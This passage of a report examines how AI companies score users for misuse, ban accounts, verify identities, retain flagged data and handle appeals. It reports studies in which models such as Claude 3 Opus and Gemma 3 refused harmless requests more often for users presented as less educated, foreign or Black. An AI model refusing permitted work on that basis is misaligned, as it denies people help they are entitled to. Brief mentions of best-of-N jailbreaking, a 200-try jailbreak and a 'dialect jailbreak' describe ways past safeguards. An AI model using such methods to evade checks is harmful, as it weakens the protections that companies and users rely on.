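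Independent researchers cannot use Daybreak Red, however good their record, because they have no institution to vouch for them. OpenAI's comparison of GPT-6 Astra with and without the setting for vetted defenders suggests that ineligible users can be shut out of a whole type of work, though it compared settings rather than people. The lower tier requires a paid plan and a security key, which are harder for a volunteer in a poor country to afford than for a consultant.

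### Russian passports and Claude

Some users have publicly complained that they lost their accounts because of an identity check. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned* (2026) reports that people with Russian passports said in October 2026 that Anthropic suspended them immediately after they submitted the document. One was a Russian citizen in New Zealand, where Anthropic officially offers Claude. This user had a four-year visa and a subscription, and Anthropic had taken a payment two days earlier. Other Russians in Georgia and Armenia described similar problems.

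Anthropic had not confirmed that nationality was the cause, and it had not commented on the complaints when Meduza reported them. Its published policy restricted access by country and region, not by citizenship. The user in Georgia published a letter in which Anthropic's security team cited "a large number of signals associated with your account" and said that staff had reviewed them. The letter did not identify the violation, and Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) cautioned that nobody had independently verified that it was authentic.

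At least three explanations are plausible. Anthropic may have treated a Russian passport as grounds for a ban. It may have treated the passport as evidence that the user was in Russia, where the company does not offer service. Or other signals may have led to both the identity check and the ban, and the passport made little difference. The Moscow Times' *Пользователи ИИ от Claude в России пожаловались на блокировку аккаунтов* (2026) describes users in Russia who had started losing accounts earlier that month, on October 1, including one who had paid $200 a month for more than a year. Those users were in an unsupported country, so their bans fit the published rules in a way that the New Zealand case does not.

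Chinese users' experience is some evidence against a rule based on nationality alone. China is also an unsupported country, but some people kept using Claude after passing a check with a Chinese passport, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access*. One user passed on October 31 but lost the account after a second review on November 12, when an updated policy on location and company ownership took effect. Anthropic could still treat Russian and Chinese passports differently. All these reports come from people who chose to post about their accounts, and Russians who passed without trouble had little reason to post.

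Treating a passport as evidence of location could look accurate and still exclude every legitimate user it affects. Suppose 1,000 people with Russian passports complete the check, of whom 700 are in Russia using VPNs and 300 live in countries where Claude is available. If Anthropic banned all of them, 70 percent of the bans would be correct under its location rule. But all 300 people living abroad would be wrongly banned, a false positive rate of 100 percent. A residence permit, a local phone bill or a visa could separate the two groups. Refusing to look at such evidence because it costs too much would be a form of de-risking, like a bank dropping all its small remittance firms.

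The number of people affected is unknown. Anthropic banned 11.4 million Claude accounts in the first half of 2026, according to 袁, and many of them may have been automated or duplicate accounts. A 1 percent error rate would mean 114,000 wrongful bans.

### Moderation errors by dialect and language

The detectors that read users' messages can also burden some groups more than others. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, review evidence that moderation systems often react to how people write instead of what they mean. A 2019 study they cite found that classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive as they were other tweets. Part of the problem came from the people who labeled the training data. When researchers told them a tweet's likely dialect, they were significantly less likely to call it offensive.

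Another study in the review tested four models on harmless sentences in which people used reclaimed slurs about their own group. The models classified only about 18 to 40 percent of these correctly, but classified harmless swearing almost perfectly. Sabadin and colleagues attribute this difference to training data that contained many examples of harmless swearing and few of reclaimed slurs. Security work may have a similar problem, since defenders and attackers both use words such as "payload" and "exploit". If so, training a detector on many examples of ordinary defensive work should improve it.

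Sabadin and colleagues also tested five openly available systems, from a list of banned words to recent AI models, on hateful and harmless sentences in 11 languages. In 51 of 55 combinations of system and language, the system separated the two less well than an individual native speaker did. The results for one of the stronger systems, Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, show why a false positive rate can mislead when nobody reports the miss rate with it:

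| Language | Harmless sentences flagged | Implicit hate missed |
|---|---|---|
| English | 26.2% | 8.6% |
| Arabic | 28.7% | 63.4% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 19.9% | 77.1% |

The system's false positive rate was lowest for Hindi, but that rate alone is a misleading measure of how well it treats Hindi speakers, because the system could barely tell hateful Hindi sentences from harmless ones and flagged fewer of both. If an AI company made the system more sensitive to catch more harm in Hindi, it would probably also flag many more honest Hindi speakers.

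Two of the three researchers work for Tuteliq, which builds its own safety systems. They tested the AI models on hate speech, although those models were built to judge requests to chatbots, and they did not test OpenAI's or Anthropic's detectors. The results are good evidence that a safety classifier can work much worse in some languages, but they don't show whether speakers of those languages lose more accounts. That depends on how each company turns flagged messages into a score.

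A company needs a fairly large test to check whether its detector makes more errors in some languages than in others. If a detector has the same 10 percent error rate in ten languages and the company tests it on 100 sentences in each, chance alone would produce an average gap of 9.2 percentage points between the best and worst results. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that about 200 sentences per language would give an 80 percent chance of detecting one language with an error rate 10 points higher than the rest. Detecting a 5-point difference would take about 800 per language.

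### Refusals that depend on who the user seems to be

A model may also answer differently because of what it infers about a user, even if the company has assigned no risk score. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that a small open model's inference about a user's intent affected whether it refused, while its inference about the user's gender did not. A safety team would want roughly this result, provided the inference about intent does not itself depend on the user's background.

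Older models' refusals sometimes depended on who the user appeared to be. Li, Chen and Saphra (2024), in *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, gave GPT-3.5 short user biographies along with requests for censored or illegal information. The model refused more often when the supposed user was younger, female or Asian American. The user's favorite football team could also change how often it refused.

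*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested models on harmless multiple-choice questions, with and without a user biography. Claude 3 Opus refused almost 11 percent of the questions when the biography described a less educated, non-native English speaker, and 3.61 percent when there was no biography. For less educated users from Iran or Russia, it refused some questions about nuclear power, anatomy and weapons that it answered for other users. GPT-4 and Llama 3 did not refuse these users more often than they did with no biography. All these models are far behind current ones, so the results show that such a bias can occur but do not show that it persists in current models.

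More recent evidence is mixed. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) asked two open models to complete sentences from Wikipedia. Qwen 3 never refused, but Gemma 3 was 7.5 percentage points more likely to refuse a user described as a Black man than one described as a white man with the same job and request.

Haq and Saldías call it a "dialect jailbreak" that the model refused far less when the instruction was in African American English or Singaporean English and did not state an identity. Their counts suggest a simpler explanation for much of this effect. Each version of the test had 2,219 requests, and nearly all the refusals were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt:

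| How the user appeared | Evasive answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Stated that he was Black | 630 | 28% |
| Wrote in African American English | 116 | 5% |
| Wrote in standard English, with no stated identity | 95 | 4% |
| Wrote in Singaporean English | 16 | 0.7% |

The other two versions, in which the user said he was white or Singaporean, together produced 848 evasions, or about 19 percent. Adding any personal description therefore seems to have caused most of the increase, and saying that the user was Black added to it. African American English did about as well as standard English without a description. The researchers wrote the dialect prompts themselves, with help from a language model, so real speakers might get different results.

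*No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) found that the choice of model affected wrongful refusals most, followed by the task and then the persona (the user's apparent identity). Newer model families mostly refused less, but newer versions of Gemma refused more, which may help explain Haq and Saldías's results. A company should therefore repeat these tests with each new model, and include real accounts with long histories as well as invented biographies.

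### What discrimination law covers

US law recognizes disparate impact in only some areas. The Supreme Court applied it to employment in Griggs v. Duke Power (1971), ruling against a company whose job requirements disproportionately excluded Black applicants and had no proven connection to the work. Congress later wrote the rule into employment law. In 2015 the court recognized similar claims in housing, but neither the employment rule nor the housing rule covers a person's chatbot subscription.

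In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. That December the Justice Department dropped disparate impact from its own regulations for organizations that receive federal money. An executive order can't repeal a statute, so workers can still sue their employers for disparate impact. The order probably changed little for people who lose a Claude or ChatGPT account, because no federal disparate-impact law clearly covered that loss before.

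Two federal laws might apply when a provider discriminates intentionally. The law on public accommodations names places such as hotels, restaurants and theaters, and probably does not cover an online AI service. The other, Section 1981, dates from 1866 and protects the right to make contracts, which could include a subscription. It covers race and ethnic background but not country of origin as such, and courts have disagreed about whether it stops private companies from discriminating against noncitizens.

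California law looks more promising for users in the state. Its Unruh Civil Rights Act applies to all businesses, and California's highest court has allowed a claim under it against an online payment company. The Act bans discrimination based on citizenship, immigration status and primary language, as well as race and national origin. If an AI company banned Californians for being Russian citizens, those users would have a serious argument, unless federal law required the ban. But a claim under the Act generally requires proof of intentional discrimination, so a VPN rule that happened to affect more Russians would be much harder to challenge.

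British law is broader because it covers services and does not require intent. The Equality Act 2010 prohibits indirect discrimination, its term for something close to disparate impact, and its definition of race includes nationality. A company can defend a neutral rule by showing that the rule is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Preventing cyberattacks is clearly a legitimate aim, so a court would probably focus on whether a less burdensome rule would have worked. A company can't normally use this defense if it refuses people because of their nationality. Applying the Act to a provider based abroad could raise further legal questions.

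In the European Union, the Racial Equality Directive also covers services and indirect discrimination, but it protects racial and ethnic origin and expressly excludes differences in treatment based on nationality. A Russian living in Berlin might instead rely on the EU's 2018 geo-blocking regulation, which limits when sellers can refuse customers because of their nationality or place of residence. The user in New Zealand would turn to that country's Human Rights Act, which covers services and defines national origin to include citizenship.

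These laws give little direct help in most of the five hard cases, because working nights, being new to a service, using a VPN and lacking an employer are not protected characteristics. A night worker in Britain could try to show that a rule about hours particularly disadvantaged one sex or ethnic group, but would need statistics that the company may never have collected. Legal compliance is therefore a low standard for fairness, since a company could heavily burden security researchers for no good reason without breaking any of these laws.

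### Whether unequal risk justifies unequal burdens

A company might reply that it applies the same standard to everyone, and that some groups get more flags because more of their members misuse the model. This argument is strong because, in the example of groups A and B, equalizing the false positive rates would make the company miss 400 more misusers, whose victims also deserve protection. Some of those victims may belong to group A.

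Chouldechova's identity gives a way to test the reply. If precision and recall are the same in both groups, the ratio of the groups' false positive rates equals the ratio of their odds of misuse. In the first scoring example, with 1,000 users, security professionals had a false positive rate of 33 percent, about 18 times the rate of just under 2 percent for everyone else. To justify that gap by risk alone, the company would need evidence that the odds of misuse were also 18 times as high among security professionals. If the odds were only twice as high, most of the gap would come from the detector working badly for them.

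The evidence about risk can also be circular. Suppose two groups each contain 1,000 misusers, and a company investigates the first twice as thoroughly. It might find 400 misusers in the first and 200 in the second, then conclude that the first group is twice as dangerous. Comparing random samples from both groups would avoid this mistake, but misuse is so rare that the samples would have to be very large.

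The type of risk also matters. About 5 to 7 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later judged to have broken its usage policy or commercial terms, according to 袁. These violations can include using Claude from an unsupported country. A Russian passport may be fairly good evidence of that violation, but it is very weak evidence that someone is planning a cyberattack. A company that combined both risks in one score could treat a Russian programmer in Tbilisi as dangerous because many other Russians connect from Moscow.

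The same restriction can harm one user far more than another, even if both are equally likely to be misusing a model. Suppose a company suspends flagged accounts until their owners show identification, which prevents $20,000 in harm when the owner is malicious. For someone with a passport, the check takes perhaps $5 worth of time, so it is justified if the chance of misuse is above 0.025 percent. A refugee with no accepted papers loses the whole account. If that loss came to $2,000, the suspension would be justified only above the 9 percent threshold from the earlier ban example. So if 0.9 percent of flagged users were malicious, the company would be justified in asking the passport holder for identification, but not in suspending the refugee's account.

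The company could accept other evidence, such as a letter from a university or a refugee agency, without relaxing its standards for attackers. This would cost more per case than a passport scan. But probably only a small share of users would need it, and the company would be paying to fix a problem that its own rule created.

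## What scoring and identity checks cost in privacy

Suppose a nurse suspects that a patient's chart shows a dangerous dose and asks ChatGPT how much of the drug would be fatal, and a monitoring system flags the question. The company now holds a record it might otherwise have deleted, and collecting it is itself a privacy harm. Its software may also infer something the nurse never disclosed, such as a risk of suicide. The company could reuse the record, perhaps to train a model or answer a police request. And the nurse may self-censor by not asking the next question.

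A remedy for one of these harms can leave the others in place. If the company deletes the conversation but keeps the label "suicide risk", it still holds an inference about the person. A more accurate detector would make fewer false inferences, but a correct inference can be more intrusive than a false one because it may reveal something the person has told nobody.

### Reading for safety and reading for advertising

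The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out a theory of privacy called contextual integrity in *Privacy in Context* (2010). In this theory, people lose privacy when information moves in a way that breaks the norms of the setting where they shared it. Describing such a flow requires identifying the person the information is about, the sender, the recipient, the kind of information and the terms on which it moves. For example, a patient expects a doctor to send a diagnosis to a specialist but not to an employer. Only the recipient and the terms differ between the two cases.

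A company could use the same words in the nurse's question to catch a poisoner or to sell sleeping pills. For safety, a classifier or a small review team receives the question, and the company uses the result to prevent serious harm. For advertising, the recipients may include marketers, and the company profits from a worry that the nurse raised to get help. Under Nissenbaum's test, a new flow of information should serve the purposes of the setting, and preventing poisonings meets that standard much more easily than selling pills does.

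The difference lasts only if the company keeps its use of data for safety separate from its use for advertising. According to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, OpenAI's US privacy policy of September 2026 says that people on the Free and Go plans get ads based on their interests and ad history, and that OpenAI shares data with some marketing partners. This does not show that OpenAI uses safety flags to choose ads. The one documented link between the two uses favors the user, because OpenAI shows no ads to accounts it has moved to the teenage version of ChatGPT.

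Contextual integrity gives less guidance where norms are unsettled, as they are for chatbots. Someone who treats ChatGPT as a search engine may expect the company to log everything, while someone who treats it as a therapist may expect confidentiality except when a life is in danger. Disclosing the monitoring in a privacy policy doesn't resolve these conflicting expectations, because few people read privacy policies.

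### What continuous scoring has to keep

Behavioral risk scoring requires keeping at least a running record for each account, whereas a request-level filter can discard each request after checking it. Detecting an attack spread over weeks may also require keeping the text of the requests.

When a user on one of Anthropic's consumer plans deletes a chat, the company normally removes it from storage within 30 days. If automated systems flag the chat as a violation, Anthropic keeps the text for up to two years and the classification scores for up to seven, according to its *How long do you store my data?* A score could therefore remain on file for five years after the text was deleted, when nobody could check whether the flag had been right. In the invented population of 10 million accounts, a company with these rules would hold conversations from almost 100,000 honest users to keep those of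 900 misusers.

A flag can also override a user's choice about training. ConductAtlas quotes a clause from Anthropic's privacy policy under which the company uses flagged conversations to improve its models, including their ability to detect harmful content, even if the user has opted out. Anthropic has a good reason to want this data, because training a detector on wrongly flagged chats would help it stop flagging similar ones. But when the detector wrongly flags an honest user, the company can use a conversation that the user had asked it not to use.

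How long OpenAI keeps user data depends on the product. For the API, it keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default, and these can include prompts, answers and classifier outputs. It can keep them longer if the law requires it or if that is reasonably necessary to protect its services or other people. For consumers in Europe, OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* allows it to monitor any content for misuse and to keep a banned account's data with no fixed time limit. Keeping the data is a reasonable way to recognize a returning attacker, but the same rule applies to people banned by mistake.

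The same policy lets OpenAI share personal data with government authorities and "industry peers" to prevent fraud or illegal activity. Another company could therefore learn that OpenAI flagged a user, although the policy does not show how often OpenAI shares data this way. US authorities can also delay the deletion of a user's data. OpenAI (2025) commits in its law enforcement policy to preserve the data for 90 days after a valid request, and for another 90 if the authorities ask again.

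### Notes that carry over between conversations

A company can keep a short note about a user's conversations instead of keeping the whole conversations in view. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", which a specially trained model writes when a conversation contains signs of serious danger. If a user talks on Monday about wanting to hurt a former partner and asks on Thursday how to find someone's address, the summary lets ChatGPT connect the two. OpenAI uses the summaries for suicide, self-harm and harm to others, and may explore similar methods for biology and cybersecurity.

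In OpenAI's tests of difficult cases that ran across several conversations, the summaries raised GPT-5.5 Instant's rate of safe responses by 52 percent for harm to others and by 39 percent for suicide and self-harm. In everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between answers written with and without the summaries. A brief summary also reveals less than a full transcript.

The note is also an inference about a person, and it can be wrong. OpenAI scored more than 4,000 summaries and reported an average of 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy. That average could mean that most notes were slightly imprecise, or that about five in six were perfect and the rest got the lowest score of 1, which would be much worse for the people concerned. The nurse who asked about a fatal dose could get more guarded answers for weeks because of a badly worded note.

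OpenAI keeps the summaries for a "limited time" but does not say how long. The right period probably depends on the danger. A suicidal crisis may pass in days, while someone could plan a cyberattack for months. Extending the method to cybersecurity would therefore create pressure to keep the summaries longer.

### Monitoring text that the company's staff can't read

Many businesses want zero data retention, in which the AI company keeps neither prompts nor answers after processing them. Scoring over time conflicts with this. Since June 9, 2026, Anthropic has required 30 days of retention for its Mythos-class models, which include Fable 5. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, where an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will work.

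Anthropic's staff can't read the retained text by default. If the company's systems flag something, a small group of approved reviewers can look at it, and they can't alter the log that records each time they do. Many customers in regulated industries still found the rule difficult because some of them cannot legally show certain records to outsiders.

OpenAI and Anthropic have responded with similar designs. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) introduced Private Safety Processing in August. Either the customer stores the text, or OpenAI stores it encrypted with keys the customer controls. Automated systems look for patterns across related requests and send OpenAI only the category and severity of a problem. The customer gets the full alert and can decide whether to show OpenAI the text.

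Anthropic announced its version, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, alongside Fable 5.1, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that software will analyze a moving window of traffic and send its flags directly to the customer's team. Some eligible customers can use Fable models with zero retention until they get the system, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*.

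Customers can't always choose how OpenAI handles their data. OpenAI requires Private Safety Processing for any project that uses the specialized model GPT-6 Cyber with zero retention. In its developer documentation, it also reserves the right, after written notice, to withdraw zero retention from particular customers and move them to one of two other arrangements. In one, OpenAI holds encrypted logs that its staff don't review unless the law requires it. In the other, which OpenAI can impose to investigate or prevent severe risks, staff may read content that the classifiers flag.

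These systems protect customers well against curious employees and a breach at the AI company. They protect much less against inferences about customers from their text, because software still analyzes it. They can also make errors harder for the AI company to find. If OpenAI receives only "cyber, high severity", it can't tell from that signal whether the customer was attacking a network or defending one.

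Sending alerts to the customer partly makes up for this. A hospital's own security team could see at once that the nurse's question was routine. But the nurse might rather have a stranger at OpenAI read it than a colleague, especially if the question was personal. For some employees, disclosure to their employer is a worse loss of privacy than disclosure to the AI company.

Individual subscribers do not get these protections. Private Safety Processing does not cover consumer ChatGPT plans, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*, and Anthropic already retained its consumers' chats. A bank can negotiate and pay for its own storage, so it gets stronger protection than someone who talks to Claude about a divorce.

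### Who holds the passport and the selfie

OpenAI and Anthropic both use Persona to verify users' identities. According to Persona's help center, the business requesting the check can see the user's documents and decides how long to keep them. The user's privacy therefore depends mostly on each AI company's instructions to Persona, which both companies disclose only in part.

| | OpenAI age check | OpenAI identity check | Anthropic identity check |
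|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the ID and selfie | Persona | Persona | Persona |
| What the AI company can see | A date of birth or an age estimate, not the images | Not stated in its verification guide | The records, through Persona's platform, when needed |
| How long the images last | Up to 7 days after verification | Not stated in its verification guide | Anthropic sets a limit but does not state it in its guide |

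The age check has the clearest protections of the three. Users can cover the document number before they upload the ID. Once an adult completes the check, OpenAI stops predicting that account's age from its conversations and hours of use. Sharing an ID for a week may be worthwhile to end indefinite age prediction. But OpenAI still monitors the account for misuse, and it doesn't offer verification to every account.

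OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, its guide to the identity check, gives no retention period. The user who started the thread *We need to talk about org verification* on OpenAI's forum quoted terms that allow Persona to keep face-scan data for up to three years after a person last interacts with it. The user also pointed out that Persona's software lets its clients retrieve submitted IDs, though this does not show that OpenAI does so.

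OpenAI lets each person verify only one account or organization, and it can't enforce that limit unless someone keeps a record of who has already verified. That record could be a scrambled code derived from the document number instead of the photograph. The code would still reveal repeat attempts and would be less useful to a thief, although a thief who knew the method could try to guess the document numbers.

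Anthropic says it does not copy the images to its own systems, though it may look at them to review an appeal. It does not use them to train its models. An earlier version of Anthropic's guide let Persona use the data to improve its fraud prevention, and the current version lets Anthropic's partners use it for "verification and fraud prevention". This reuse is limited, but a face that someone submits to access Claude could help protect Persona's other clients.

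### Discord's stolen IDs and Persona's exposed code

In September 2025, hackers broke into the customer support system of Discord, a chat platform popular with gamers, and exposed ID photos that users had submitted for age checks. Discord told affected users that the intruders had access between September 20 and 22. The company said about 70,000 people had their ID photos exposed, while the hackers claimed to have more than 2 million photos, SecurityWeek reported. Discord blamed a support contractor, 5CA, which denied that its systems had been compromised, according to BeyondMachines' *Discord reports breach at third-party customer service provider exposing user information* (2025).

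The contractor had the photos because it used them to review appeals about age. Many of the victims had probably appealed an age decision they thought was wrong, so some people the system misjudged also had their IDs exposed. A company can delete IDs promptly from its main verification system and still leave copies in an appeals inbox.

In February 2026, security researchers found 53 megabytes of Persona's readable source code on an openly accessible test server. Persona's director of security wrote in *Post-incident review* (Harris, 2026) that the code was the part that runs in every user's browser, that the server held no customer data, and that the company shut it down 24 minutes after its security team learned of the discovery.

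Gioino (2026) reports in *Discord distances itself from Peter Thiel–backed verification software* that Persona's code showed the company offers 269 kinds of checks, including comparing faces with watchlists and searching for news that links a person to terrorism or espionage. Rick Song, Persona's chief executive, replied that these were options and that a client checking ages would not need them all. In *the watchers, pt. 2*, vmfunc (2026) pressed Song about a Persona server named "openai-watchlistdb", which had been running since November 2023. The name suggests that Persona screened people against lists for OpenAI, but it does not establish whom Persona screened or which lists it used.

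*KYC & Identity Verification Breach Tracker (2026)* (Frigo, 2026) lists incidents at several other verification companies, including an unprotected database that the news site Cybernews attributed to IDmerit. Frigo co-founded a competitor, so the list is also marketing. By contrast, according to OpenAI, hackers who breached Mixpanel, a company that analyzed traffic on OpenAI's developer site, got some users' analytics data but no chats or government IDs, because OpenAI had never given Mixpanel any.

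### Whether monitoring makes people ask less

The best-known evidence on self-censorship comes from Wikipedia. In *Chilling Effects* (2016), the legal scholar Jonathon Penney counted monthly views of 48 articles on subjects related to terrorism, such as car bombs and the Taliban, from January 2012 to August 2014. That period includes the months before and after June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed how much internet traffic the US National Security Agency could monitor.

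Penney used an interrupted time series design, fitting a trend to the months before the revelations and testing whether traffic departed from it afterward. Views immediately fell by roughly 20 to 30 percent, depending on the calculation, and the trend went from rising to falling. Less sensitive articles did not follow the same pattern, so a general decline in Wikipedia's traffic is an unlikely explanation.

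Monthly totals can't show who stopped reading or why. Interest in terrorism also rises and falls with the news, and the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 may have raised traffic just before the revelations. Views of the article on Hamas had jumped during fighting in Gaza, but Penney still found a decline without that article. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found a similar fall in Google searches for terms that people thought might get them into trouble with the US government. Together, the two studies are fairly good evidence that publicity about surveillance discourages some lawful reading.

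What this implies for AI companies is less clear. They can't imprison anyone, which should make their monitoring less frightening. But a ChatGPT user may get a warning that names the account, while Wikipedia readers never saw a sign that they were being watched. For *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (2024), Zhang and colleagues interviewed 19 people who used AI chatbots. Some left out or falsified sensitive details, or asked only general questions. Others shared personal information because they wanted a useful answer. The study is too small to measure how common these habits are, and it did not test whether risk scoring changes them.

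Self-censorship could make a detector look better. If half of the flagged legitimate users in the invented population learned to avoid the topics that get them flagged, and the misusers didn't change their behavior, precision would double from 0.9 to 1.8 percent. The company would see fewer false alarms, but only because tens of thousands of people had stopped asking questions they were entitled to ask.

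### European limits, and the data that fairness tests need

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits how companies can use personal data for scoring. A company must collect the data for specified purposes and must not reuse it in ways incompatible with those purposes. It must also limit the data to what those purposes require and keep it in identifiable form no longer than necessary. Biometric data that a company processes to identify someone uniquely, such as a face template, gets extra protection.

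These rules don't prohibit risk scoring. Preventing fraud and abuse can be a legitimate interest, which is one of the legal grounds for using data without consent. Users can object to processing that relies on this ground, and the company must then stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue. A company could probably show such reasons while investigating a cyberattack, but it would have more trouble justifying a seven-year-old score based on a borderline question about cookies.

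Data minimization means collecting only the data necessary for each decision. To let an adult out of the teenage version of ChatGPT, OpenAI needs only a yes or no on whether the person is over 18, yet it may receive a full date of birth. The date is useful for a 16-year-old, because ChatGPT can then switch to the adult version on their 18th birthday.

Data minimization can conflict with fairness. To check whether a detector wrongly flags one ethnic group more often than others, a company has to know some users' ethnicity, which the GDPR treats as especially sensitive. Leaving ethnicity out of a detector's inputs does not make it fair. Amsterdam's welfare model never used nationality, but the city could discover the model's bias only by comparing results across nationalities.

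Testing a detector for bias may require data on many people. Suppose it wrongly flags 1 percent of majority users and 2 percent of users from an ethnic minority. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that gap, a company would need about 2,300 people in each group. If the minority made up 1 percent of users, a random sample would have to include about 230,000 people, nearly all of whom would reveal their ethnicity only to help the company find the 2,300 minority users.

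A company can reduce the loss of privacy by asking for explicit consent and inviting more volunteers from small groups. It could also have an outside researcher hold the answers, receive the flags labeled with code numbers, and return only totals. Volunteers may differ from other users, since people who distrust the company are less likely to take part. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets developers use sensitive data to detect bias under strict conditions, but only for systems it classifies as high-risk. Systems that score chatbot accounts for misuse probably don't fall into that category.

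### Proving a fact without giving a name

Some of the conflict between identification and privacy is avoidable. An anonymous credential lets people prove one fact about themselves, such as being over 18 or being a real person, without revealing who they are. The process has three steps:

1. An issuer, such as a government office, checks the person's documents and signs a digital credential, which stays on the person's device.
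2. When an AI company asks for proof, the device shows that it holds a validly signed credential without disclosing the name behind it.
3. A limit on reuse stops one person from passing the check thousands of times.

Privacy Pass, an internet standard since 2024, was designed to help people who use privacy tools such as VPNs, because websites often make them solve puzzles to prove they aren't bots. A visitor who solves one puzzle gets a batch of tokens they can use later instead of solving more.

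One form of Privacy Pass uses blind signatures, in which the issuer signs a token without seeing it. In a toy example where all arithmetic uses remainders after division by 33, the user's device picks the token 5 and the secret blinding number 2. It multiplies 5 by 2³ to get 40, which leaves a remainder of 7, and sends the 7 to the issuer. The issuer uses its secret key to turn 7 into 28. The device divides 28 by 2 to get 14, the issuer's signature on the token 5.

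Anyone can check the signature by cubing it: 14³ is 2,744, which leaves a remainder of 5. The issuer has seen only 7 and 28, and the AI company sees only 5 and 14. Even if the two shared these numbers, they could not use them to match the token to the person, because a token of 13 and a blinding number of 4 would also have produced 7. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long. To limit reuse, the company keeps a list of spent tokens and rejects any token on it.

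*Personhood Credentials* (2024), by Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, proposes limiting fake accounts by having an issuer give each person at most one credential. The person's device would use it to create a different pseudonym for each service. An AI company could then see that two accounts belonged to the same credential and ban both, but it could not learn the owner's name or recognize them on another company's service.

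With anonymous credentials limited to one per person, opening thousands of fake accounts, like those used to copy Claude's answers, would be about as hard as with an ID check, and Anthropic would not have to collect passports. But Anthropic would have no name to give the police. People could also sell or lend their credentials, and if several issuers each gave out one per person, someone could collect several.

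The mathematics protects only the credential itself. If the user pays with a personal card or logs in from a home internet address, the company can still identify them. Timing can also reveal who a user is. If the issuer signs only one token at 3:02 a.m. and somebody uses one at 3:03, it's easy to guess whose it was.

One-use tokens prevent the company from linking the sessions of a slow attack. The UK's AI Security Institute used up to 200 tries per request in its jailbreak of GPT-5.3-Codex. If each person got 50 tokens a day and each try used one, an attacker would need four days for 200 tries, but the company could not tell that one person made them all. A lasting pseudonym would let the company count the attempts, but also build a history of everything else that person asked.

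A company could therefore use anonymous credentials to check age and limit duplicate accounts while keeping pseudonymous histories for its riskiest capabilities. The nurse could ask about a fatal dose without giving a name, but if the company stored that question under a lasting pseudonym, the record could still affect how ChatGPT answered the nurse's next question.

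## Notice, explanation and appeal

A student on a cybersecurity course pays for a chatbot's best model and uses it over a weekend for an assignment about exploits. The company's software flags the account, and from Sunday evening a weaker model answers the student's questions. Nobody tells the student, who gets poor code and hands in the assignment late.

The company may owe this student notice that the restriction exists, an explanation of it, and an appeal to someone who can reverse it. A company can provide one of these without the others. For example, it can announce a ban without explaining it, or explain a block that nobody has the power to lift. Notice matters most for this student, because people don't appeal restrictions they don't know about.

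### How much process a restriction deserves

The US Supreme Court set out a test for how much procedure a person deserves in Mathews v. Eldridge (1976). The government had stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits without holding a hearing first. The court weighed:

- how much the person stands to lose
- how likely the existing procedure is to produce a mistake, and how far more procedure would reduce that risk
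- how much of a burden the extra procedure would put on the government

Eldridge lost. The agency had told him its reasons in advance and let him reply in writing, and he could still get a full hearing afterward, with back pay if he won. The court also thought the medical reports behind such decisions were fairly reliable.

The test comes from the constitutional guarantee of due process, which binds governments but not private companies. People MiDAS accused of fraud could invoke it against Michigan officials, but a ChatGPT subscriber can't invoke it against OpenAI.

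It is still a useful test of good practice. In the invented population, about 991 of every 1,000 flagged accounts belong to legitimate users. Suppose the company bans all 1,000 and each wrongful ban costs $2,000. Suppose also that a review costs $150, the amount large US banks spent per alert. If reviewers clear half of the legitimate users, reviewing all 1,000 accounts costs $150,000 and prevents about $990,000 in losses. Some attackers will fool the reviewers, but letting 5 percent of the nine misusers back in would cause only about $9,000 in expected harm.

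If the restriction is a delay that costs each user $1, the same reviews would save less than $500. A company can therefore justify skipping individual review for a short delay, but not for a ban. To give notice, the company only has to display a line of text, so the only serious reason to withhold it is security.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic offer

The two companies' published rules differ by type of restriction:

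| Restriction | What the user can learn | Who can reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: deactivated account | An email, and a public list of possible reasons | OpenAI's staff, through an appeal form |
| OpenAI: blocked safety identifier | An error message that the identifier is blocked | Nobody at present |
| OpenAI: failed Daybreak verification | The result, but not the checks behind it | Support can't override it, though some users get another attempt |
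| Anthropic: banned account | A public list of possible reasons | Anthropic's Safeguards team, through an appeal form |
| Anthropic: failed identity check | Common causes, such as a blurry photo | The user can retry, then ask staff for help |

The rule on safety identifiers is the hardest to defend, because even OpenAI's high-confidence decisions will sometimes be wrong. A business can have OpenAI's warnings and deactivation notices sent to its own support team, which might discover the mistake, but the business is still supposed to keep blocked users from signing up again.

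A failed Daybreak verification does less damage because the person keeps an ordinary account. OpenAI is more open with users it has already approved. If it blocks their work unexpectedly, they may see a message that their request went to a fallback model, and they can ask support to investigate.

The public lists of reasons give users little help in working out why they lost access. OpenAI's list for deactivated accounts includes prohibited content, shared API keys, signs that someone has stolen the account, and failure to complete an identity check. OpenAI asks people who appeal to describe their usage, which is difficult if they don't know which usage led to the deactivation. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* tells banned users that they must log in to the banned account to reach the appeal form, and warns of longer response times than normal.

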